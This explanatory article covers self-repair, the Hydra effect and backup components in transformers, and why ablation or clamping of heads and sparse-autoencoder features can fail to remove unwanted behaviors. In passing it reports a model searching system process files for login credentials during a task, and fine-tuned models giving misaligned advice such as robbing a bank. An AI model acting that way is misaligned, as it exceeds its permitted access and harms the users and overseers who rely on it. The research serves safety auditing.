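# Self-Repair and Redundancy: Why Ablation-Based Fixes Can Fail in Language Models

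## Ablation, clamping and the idea of fixing a behavior by removing a part

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ablating part of the network means replacing that part's output with zero or some other stand-in value while the rest of the network runs as before. Researchers use ablation mainly to find out what a part does by observing how the model's output changes without it, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions.

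Ablation can also be used to fix a behavior. If one part of a model seems to produce an unwanted behavior, such as writing insecure code or giving criminal advice, an engineer can keep that part switched off or hold it at a chosen value, which researchers call clamping. These ablation-based fixes are appealing because they need no retraining and are meant to leave the rest of the model alone. But when one part of a language model stops contributing, later parts often make up some of the loss. This self-repair makes it harder both to identify which part causes a behavior and to remove that behavior.

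### How a transformer adds up its parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention heads, which work side by side within an attention layer, bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, made up of many neurons) process each token position separately. Heads, neurons and MLP layers are all components in the sense used here: each computes an output and adds it to the vector, and none overwrites what is already there. The running sum is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer's step as

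z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) the attention layer's output and m(l) the MLP layer's output.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the sum. To do this, the model that McGrath and colleagues studied divides each number in the vector by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies it by a learned factor. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

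The residual stream is a sum, so an analyst can measure how much one component added to a given logit by passing its output alone through the unembedding, with the normalizing factor held fixed. But every later component also takes the stream as input. Removing an early component's output changes that input, so the final logit may not fall by the amount the component had added.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

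Ablating a component requires choosing what to put in its place. Suppose a head's output on one prompt is (4, 1, 0) and everything else in the stream adds up to (1, 2, 2). The head's output averages (3, 0, 1) over many prompts, and is (2, −1, 3) on another prompt picked at random.

| Intervention | Head's output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 2) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
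| Mean ablation | (3, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 3) |
| Resample ablation | (2, −1, 3) | (3, 1, 5) |

If the unwanted token's logit were equal to the first number in the stream, zero ablation would lower it by 4, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2. The head is the same in each case, so the choice of replacement value alone can change how important a component looks.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the gap by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Here the deviation is (1, 1, −1). Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the deviation, and resample ablation keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from another prompt.

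Each choice has a drawback. Zeroing a head can put the stream into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Mean ablation reduces this risk, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. Resampling uses outputs that the component actually produces, but any single replacement is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. Smaller decisions also matter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes its means from 20,000 samples, with a separate mean for each token position. It also leaves the start-of-text marker untouched, since attention heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal.

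### Sparse autoencoder features and how to clamp them

Heads and neurons are awkward units to ablate or clamp, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents concepts as directions in its vector space, and has more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to separate these directions.

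It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each of a very large set of features. The decoder holds one direction per feature and tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and b is a constant. Training penalizes the distance between x and x̂. It also penalizes feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the decoder fails to rebuild.

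That error is substantial. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a normalized squared error of 0.21 for a much smaller autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The list of features may also be incomplete, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?*.

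To clamp a feature, researchers usually follow the recipe of Templeton and colleagues. They split the activation into reconstruction and error, set the chosen feature to the value they want, rebuild the reconstruction, and add the old error back. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

new activation = old activation + Σ (cᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen features and cᵢ is the value at which the analyst clamps feature i. Setting cᵢ to zero gives zero ablation of the feature. Setting it to a fixed reference average gives mean ablation, in the notation of Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. If a feature is inactive on some prompt, zeroing it there does nothing at all.

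This example uses the earlier stream (5, 3, 2) and ignores the constant b. Suppose the autoencoder finds two active features. Feature A has activation 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it contributes (3, 4, 0). Feature B has activation 2 and direction (1, 0, 0), so it contributes (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (5, 4, 0) and the error is (0, −1, 2). Zeroing feature A turns the stream into (2, −1, 2), which is feature B's contribution plus the entire error. The edit therefore leaves in place anything in the error that affects the behavior.

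Some experiments deliberately leave out the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replace the original activation with its reconstruction and run the model once with the feature and once without it. The two runs differ only in that feature, so comparing them isolates its effect. The same method would be a poor fix, because the model would lose everything the autoencoder misses.

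Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature usually had interesting effects only at values outside the feature's observed range. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically broke down, for instance into one token repeated without end. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the same paper, includes a case close to a repair, involving a feature that is active on many kinds of programming error. Given a Python session with a misspelled variable name, the model normally predicts an error message. When the feature is clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model predicts the result that the code would have given without the typo.

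### Clamping at run time and cutting the weights

Templeton and colleagues apply their clamp while the model runs, on every input and at every token position, and leave the weights unchanged. Removing the clamping code therefore restores the original model, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights has the unclamped model. According to *Steer2Edit* (2026), edits to activations also complicate standard deployment, parallel inference and later fine-tuning.

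Writing an ablation into a model's weights makes it part of every copy of the model. This is simple for an attention head, because its output passes through its own block of a weight matrix before reaching the residual stream. Setting that block to zero gives zero ablation on all inputs. A feature has no such block, since many components may write along its direction, and its activation depends on a threshold in the encoder, which is not part of the model. Deleting one piece of the model therefore does not generally reproduce the effect of clamping a feature. *Steer2Edit* and *SALVE* (2025) instead use directions or features to guide which weights to change, producing a permanently edited model that needs no intervention at run time.

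Further training can rebuild what a weight edit removed. It can also change what a feature does, so a clamp chosen for one version of a model may have a different effect on the next. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

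### From a flagged behavior to a fix

The typical case starts with an audit, a systematic search for bad behavior in a model. If it turns up a problem, an analyst looks for a feature or attention head that is active when the behavior occurs, switches it off, reruns the same prompts and sees the behavior drop.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong answers in one narrow field also misbehaved outside it. For example, a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature whose activity rose notably more after training on incorrect data than after training on correct data. They named it the "misaligned persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations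 from morally questionable characters. They then steered the models away from this feature by adding a fixed vector to the activations. This differs from clamping because the vector is the same whatever the feature's current value. Misaligned answers became rarer. They almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but the suppression was less complete in the model trained on bad legal advice.

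Activity alone is poor evidence that a feature causes a behavior, so the main evidence has to come from intervening on the feature. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much its ablation changed the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found the same problem in OpenAI's own approach, where the features whose activity differs most between a good and a bad model need not cause the bad behavior. Features that help a detector identify a concept are not much more reliable as evidence. Tiwari and colleagues tested such features using a detector trained to tell true statements from false ones. Ablating features that mattered to both the detector and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, while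 ablating features that mattered mainly to the detector flipped 6%.

In an example Guo and colleagues chose as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a statistical method ranked as most associated with the answer barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. So analysts are right to insist on an intervention before attributing a behavior to a feature.

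When ablating or clamping part of a model reduces a behavior, researchers usually infer that the part caused the behavior and that the behavior is gone. Self-repair and redundancy cast doubt on both inferences.

An ablation measures the change in output after all later components have responded to the missing part. McGrath and colleagues found, for example, that after they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. If later components restore most of what a part supplied, ablating the real source of a behavior changes little, and the analyst moves on to other candidates. The part whose removal finally produces a visible drop may be a minor contributor with no backup. Redundancy can mislead in the same way even if no component responds to the ablation. If two heads each supply enough of a signal to produce the behavior, removing either one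 leaves the behavior in place, so both will look unimportant when tested one at a time.

A behavior can also become less frequent for a different reason than the analyst assumes. Anthropic replayed a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had searched the system's process files for login credentials, and steered a feature for unsafe and risky code. Steering against the feature reduced the searching, and the model continued its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering toward the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused more often. If the analysts had counted only credential searches, the two interventions would both have looked successful.

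The evidence that a behavior is gone is a drop on the prompts the analyst happened to run. Suppose a part adds 4 to the logit of an unwanted token, and later components restore 3 of that when the part is missing, so the logit falls by only 1. Removing the part fixes prompts where the unwanted token led its nearest rival by 0.5, but not those where it led by 2, even though the part's own contribution was twice that lead. The behavior would appear to be gone in an audit that used only prompts with the 0.5 lead.

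## How self-repair is measured: direct effect against total effect

The part in the last example adds 4 to a logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 1. Both numbers describe how much the part matters, and their difference, 3, is the self-repair. Measuring self-repair requires defining both numbers precisely. McGrath and colleagues took their definitions from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

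### Direct, indirect and total effects

To measure an attention head's direct effect on the logit of a possible next token, an analyst replaces the head's output and keeps every other component's output from a normal run. To measure the total effect, the analyst makes the same replacement but lets all later components recompute from the changed residual stream. To isolate the indirect effect, which is the head's influence through later components, the analyst leaves the head's own output in place and gives the later components the outputs they have when the head's output is replaced.

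Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the logit and the other components together add 6, but those components add 9 once the head is ablated.

| Run | Head | Other components | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 6 | 10 | |
| Direct effect | 0 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Indirect effect | 4 | 9 | 13 | +3 |
| Total effect | 0 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

Passing the head's output alone through the unembedding gives its direct effect without a separate run. McGrath and colleagues compare this with the total effect, measured by ablation. They first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit, since adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

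In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a real model they need not, because the final normalization rescales everything at once. Suppose the ablation also shrinks the normalizing factor, so that every logit is 10% larger. The total effect is now −0.1 (from 10 to 9.9) and the indirect effect is +4.3 (from 10 to 14.3), while the direct effect is still −4. The direct and indirect effects sum to +0.3, which is 0.4 more than the total. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the total effect contains an interaction term of this kind, which reflects how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. Self-repair, computed as total minus direct effect, therefore includes the indirect effect and the interaction.

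Papers also use these terms differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study how changing the prompt affects the output, and treat a component as one route for that effect. They therefore call the effect of replacing a component's output indirect. McGrath and colleagues treat the component's output as the cause, so they call the effect of much the same operation total. *HydraHead* (2026) uses "direct effect" for a measurement that freezes later attention layers but lets later MLP layers respond, which means it includes any repair by those MLP layers. Readers comparing figures across papers need to check which components each experiment froze.

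### Self-repair as a difference

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a formula for a single head:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit when the head is ablated and later components are free to respond, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. The formula follows from the structure of the residual stream. With the normalizing factor fixed, the logit is the sum of the direct effects of all components, plus a constant. Ablating a head cannot alter anything earlier in the model, so

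Δlogit = ΔDE + (changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers) + (change due to normalization)

Subtracting ΔDE leaves only the changes in later computation. If no later component reacts and the normalizing factor stays put, self-repair is zero.

Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement usually contributes almost nothing to the logit in question, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is close to minus the original direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. Ablating it changes the head's own contribution by about −0.5 but the token's logit by only −0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

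McGrath and colleagues initially expected the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablation removes what the component writes toward the output, along with information that later components may need. If those components then work less well, the logit should fall further. This reasoning assumes that later components build on earlier ones. The assumption fails if some of them cancel earlier contributions or take over when those contributions are missing.

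The formula can also give a negative number, which has two possible meanings. Suppose a head lowers a logit by 0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This is real repair, because later components have restored most of the head's negative effect. Now suppose a head raises the logit by 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8. The formula again gives −0.3, but this time later components have lowered the logit by a further 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

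If ablating a head to test a fix causes downstream breakage, the unwanted token's logit falls by more than the head contributed, and the extra fall may come from general damage to the model. The formula also gives only a net amount. If some later components restore 0.4 and others lose 0.3, the result is 0.1, even though the model's later computation has changed a lot.

### Ablating whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

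McGrath and colleagues made the measurement that most later work builds on. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the network to cope with missing parts. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about Honus Wagner that stops just before naming his sport, baseball. For each prompt, the researchers took the token the intact model rated most likely and measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to that token's logit. They then resample-ablated the layers one at a time.

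The unembedding and ablation measures were poorly correlated except in late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

To find out why, they recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer than in the normal run. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which reduced the answer's logit in the normal run, reduced it less after the ablation.

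McGrath and colleagues describe these two responses with a pair of toy functions. An input u sets the value of a component x, which normally equals u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for everything downstream. In the erasure version, f = −x. In the self-repair version, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u otherwise. Suppose u is 2 and an analyst sets x to zero:

| | Normal output | Output after ablation | Direct effect | Total effect |
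|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 | 0 |

The two cases, erasure and self-repair, produce identical measurements but mean different things for a fix. Under erasure, the component's signal never reached the output, so the ablation had nothing to remove. Under self-repair, the signal reached the output before the ablation and still reaches it afterward by another route. Real erasure is partial, so some of the signal gets through. Rushing and Nanda's formula adds up all changes in later computation, so it also counts weakened erasure as self-repair. Some cancellation also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in ordinary runs of five of the seven model families they examined.

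McGrath and colleagues next compared, for every layer and prompt, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer with the summed change in the direct effects of all later layers. The two were barely related in early layers, which have almost no direct effect and act mainly through later layers. The last few layers have few layers after them to compensate. The relation was strong in the layers between, and at layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in downstream changes.

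That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss the model restored. If later layers had restored exactly half of the loss on every prompt, compensation would have explained 100% of the variance. The slope of the line relating direct effect to compensation gives the share restored. Past layer 13, the slope was below one at every layer, so the ablations still lowered the logit, though by much less than the layer's direct effect. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

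The name "Hydra effect" also fits some of these results better than others. When the researchers ablated early layers, later attention layers accounted for much of the response. When they ablated layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from later MLP layers suppressing the answer less, and little came from other attention layers taking over the work.

### Single heads on ordinary text

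Removing all the heads in an attention layer at once is a drastic change, and short factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on The Pile, a general collection of text. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters trained on The Pile, they used one million tokens. For each token, they measured every head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token and how much that logit changed when they ablated the head.

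Many heads were partly repaired. Ablating one of them lowered the logit on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, which in Pythia-1B have no attention or MLP layer after them. Only the final normalization can compensate for these heads, so part of the self-repair that the formula measures does not come from another component taking over.

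Rushing and Nanda found the same general pattern in other Pythia models, in GPT-2 and in Llama-7B, sometimes with smaller samples. Because a head typically makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that contribution was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on those tokens, but the amount differed widely between heads in the same layer.

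Self-repair varied even more between tokens. The researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair for each head ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others. The other two heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and logit change. One of these often had a large direct effect, which suggests that later computation may sometimes restore nearly all of its contribution.

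When repair exceeds the direct effect, ablating a head that supports a token makes that token more likely. In these experiments the token was the correct one, so the model's prediction improved. If the head supported an unwanted token, an engineer who ablated the head to suppress that token would make it more likely on that prompt.

The unevenness makes any single percentage of repair hard to interpret. Suppose a head's direct effect on a token is only 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.2 after the ablation. Self-repair is then 0.21, or 2,100% of the direct effect. Averaging that token with nine others at 70% gives a mean of 273%. When Rushing and Nanda averaged such ratios over all tokens, the results were too extreme to use. They got more sensible numbers by keeping only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capping each percentage between 0 and 100, but they warn that both steps affect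 the result. Capping also hides cases where self-repair exceeds the direct effect.

### Measurements in newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by averaging the loss and the repair over all prompts before taking their ratio. They also account for the whole gap between direct and total effect, apart from a small numerical error.

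Their test is the indirect-object task, long used to study attention heads. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The researchers remove heads that copy the correct name into the prediction, add up those heads' direct effects, and compare the sum with the actual fall in the score. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest such heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. About a third came from heads that normally suppress the correct name and now suppressed it less, and about half came from other heads and MLP layers. The same kind of gap appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three main copying heads in GPT-2 small changed the score by only 0.28, from a starting value of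 2.57, because backup heads compensated.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They calibrated the ablations to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model, then tested them on 2,000 new prompts. The last column below shows the repair divided by the direct contribution removed.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Change in score | Share restored |
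|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

Removing heads that supported the right answer made the three smaller models favor it slightly more. The three larger models recovered between a third and a half of the lost support. A separate comparison at a smaller loss of 0.5 logits showed a similar contrast. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while about 0.38 of it remained in the largest.

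The comparison is too narrow to show that self-repair fades in large models, because it covers one task built from 30 sentence templates and its largest model has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Self-repair also evidently depends on more than model size. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts and found about 70% of the effect restored, roughly twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size.

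Adding up changes in direct effects can also understate how much later components compensate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the remaining attention heads recovered a net of only 0.07 logits of the loss. But when Gupta and colleagues fixed the outputs of the 34 most helpful responding heads at their normal values after the ablation, the loss in the score grew from 0.58 to 0.88. These heads had therefore been limiting the loss, and the net figure may be small because other heads moved the opposite way. The researchers have not yet tested that explanation.

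Weakening a component can trigger compensation, just as removing it can. When the same researchers rounded the weights of ten copying heads in the smallest Pythia model to very low precision, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a crude rounding method, so we can infer little from the experiment about well-made compressed models.

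Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, track a "Hydra score" through training and find compensation in OLMo-1B. Their score is the largest response in any single later layer, so it does not measure the share restored. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies Rushing and Nanda's formula to one head on the indirect-object task and finds that self-repair of that head grew as the model was fine-tuned on the task. A figure measured before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterward.

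### The size of the intervention

All these studies choose a replacement value and treat the result as the effect of losing the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that such replacements remove different amounts of signal on different prompts, and sometimes have effects beyond removing it.

Researchers asked Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then expressed every possible replacement for a neuron's activation as a dose, on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron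 no longer distinguishes true from false.

Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with the midpoint, 4, removes the signal. On a scale where the true statement is +1 and the false one is −1, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes toward "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does. If another pair has activations of 5 and 3, the midpoint is still 4, but zeroing gives a dose of −4. Averaging the results of zeroing across both pairs therefore mixes two interventions of very different strength.

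Ahmad and colleagues also object to measuring the response by direct effects, which become less reliable the farther a component is from the output. This may explain why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They measured how much each downstream neuron or similar unit affected the final answer while the main neurons were held at a given dose. As the main signal weakened, 52 of 81 such units opposed the correct answer less or supported it more. One neuron in Gemma 2 went from lowering the score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9, though only at doses far beyond the main neurons' natural range.

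Within that natural range, the responses were close to straight lines, and lines the researchers fitted at three doses also predicted the results at held-out doses. This is evidence for their view that the compensation comes from connections already at work in the intact model. It also means that the amount of self-repair depends on the intervention as well as the component. The share repaired should be steadier, because under a linear response the direct loss and the compensation grow together. Outside the natural range the responses level off, so the share may not stay steady either.

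### From logits to behavior

Softmax converts logit differences into probabilities nonlinearly, so a repaired share of 70% does not necessarily mean that the behavior drops by the remaining 30%. Suppose a model chooses between an unwanted reply and a harmless one, each with probability 50%, so their logits are equal. An engineer ablates a head that adds 2 to the unwanted reply's logit. If no later component responds, that logit falls 2 below the other, and the unwanted reply's probability drops to 1/(1 + e²), about 12%. If later components restore 70% of the loss, the logit falls only 0.6 below, and the probability drops to 1/(1 + e^0.6), about 35%.

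The result also depends on where the behavior starts:

| Probability before | After ablation, no repair | After ablation, 70% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 12% | 35% |
| 90% | 55% | 83% |
| 99% | 93% | 98% |

In the bottom row, removing the head barely helps even without self-repair. Other factors also make the unwanted reply more likely, so self-repair only partly explains the failure.

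An average share also hides the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found. Suppose later components restore everything on half the prompts and 40% on the other half. The average is still 70%. If the unwanted reply starts at even odds, its probability stays at 50% on the first half and drops to 23% on the second. An audit that happened to sample mostly from the second half would make the fix look much better than it is.

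The experiments score only the next token, which may be a fact, a name, the word "true" or "false", or whatever word came next in a text. They therefore don't directly measure whole behaviors such as writing insecure code or deceiving a user. They are also best suited to components that affect the output directly. A head that passes information to other heads may have a large total effect but no direct effect, so the formula has no lost direct effect to compare against. Rushing and Nanda call this restriction a strong limitation of their work.

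The same measured self-repair can affect a longer reply differently depending on how many unwanted token choices the behavior requires. Suppose a reply contains five independent points where the model could make the unwanted choice, each with the 35% probability that remains after the ablation. If one such choice is enough to produce the behavior, it appears in 89% of replies, compared with 97% before the ablation. If the behavior requires the unwanted choice at all five points, it appears in about 0.6% of replies, down from 3%.

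## Redundant parts and dormant backups

Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated component in more than one way. How they compensate determines which parts an engineer must remove to stop a behavior, and whether ablating one part at a time can identify those parts.

### Three arrangements of two components

Suppose component A, in an early layer, and component B, in a later one, together raise an unwanted token's logit by 4. In an either-suffices pair, A and B each add 4, and a component after them subtracts any excess over 4. In a primary–backup pair, A adds 4, and B adds 4 only if A's output is missing. In an additive pair, each adds 2 regardless of what the other does.

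| Arrangement | Direct effect of A | Direct effect of B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Primary and backup | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Simple ablations cannot distinguish an either-suffices pair from a primary–backup pair. In both, removing one component causes no loss and removing both causes a loss of 4. Their direct effects differ, because B contributes 4 in an either-suffices pair and nothing in a primary–backup pair. An analyst can also tell them apart by ablating A while holding B at its normal output. The output then stays at 4 in an either-suffices pair, since B was already supplying that much, but falls to 0 in a primary–backup pair, since B can no longer respond to A's removal.

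Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 4 for A in both pairs. In the either-suffices pair, however, B's output never changes, and all of the repair comes from the later component, which stops subtracting.

Ablating an additive part reveals its full effect, but that effect can be too small to notice. If 40 components each add 0.1 to a logit, ablating any one of them lowers the logit by 0.1, and a search that ignores drops below 0.2 will discard them all. The separate drops still add up to the joint drop of 4. In the other two arrangements, the separate drops add up to zero, even though ablating all the parts together lowers the logit by 4.

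*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. A pair in which either component is enough to produce the effect is an OR gate, and a pair whose contributions add together is an ADDER gate. The paper also describes an AND gate, in which a later component needs both inputs. The AND gate is the best case for an engineer using ablation, because removing either input removes the whole effect.

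### The indirect-object circuit

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model performs the indirect-object task, in which it should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts.

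The researchers identified a circuit, a set of 26 heads that together carry out the task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and record where. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to John. Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the probability of the name they attend to.

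The researchers found the name movers by replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. They made this replacement only along routes to the logits that bypass other attention heads. To check what the name movers do, they passed a name through each one's weights. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

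Next they mean-ablated all three name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5%. They repeated the search on the ablated model, found other heads that now affected the logits directly, and labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the others, two copy both names equally, one favors the first mention of John, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

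### Testing whether a circuit is complete

The backups exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues compared the whole model's average score with its average score when only the circuit's heads were working. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's score. But a smaller circuit with no backups and no negative name movers had a gap of only about 0.1, so matching the model's normal performance doesn't show that a circuit includes the backups.

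They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, completeness. For every set of heads K within the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage. Suppose an analyst's circuit contains only A from an either-suffices pair. Removing A leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with a score of 4, and the gap exposes the omission.

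Nobody can run this test in full, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets instead, and found small gaps for random subsets and whole classes of heads. But a search that built up K one step at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore fails to account for much of what the model can do when damaged, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to ground truth for any realistic language model.

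### Ablating primaries and backups together

Gong and colleagues repeated this knockout with zero ablation and a single prompt template, and found that the score dropped by only 0.28 from 2.57. They also compared the drop from zeroing heads at the same time with the sum of the drops from zeroing them one at a time.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
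| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant by itself. Removing both groups does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate losses, whereas for random sets of heads the separate losses predict the joint loss fairly well. With both groups removed, about half the score still remains, and the model prefers the correct name on 71% of prompts. If naming Mary were the unwanted behavior, an engineer who removed all 11 heads would still see it most of the time.

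Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct contribution. The eight documented backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and this rose by 1.11 to 1.68. The rest of the compensation came from the other 133 heads, whose combined direct contribution rose from −0.77 to +0.39. Their gain of 1.16 was slightly larger than that of the backups.

Backups do not protect every stage of the circuit equally. In the same experiments, zeroing only the S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31, as large as the drop from zeroing all 11 copying heads. The name movers need the S-inhibition signal to select the right name, so an engineer could do as much by cutting that signal as by finding and zeroing every copying head.

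### Interaction effects

The excess of a joint loss over the separate losses is an interaction. For two components,

interaction = joint loss − loss without A − loss without B

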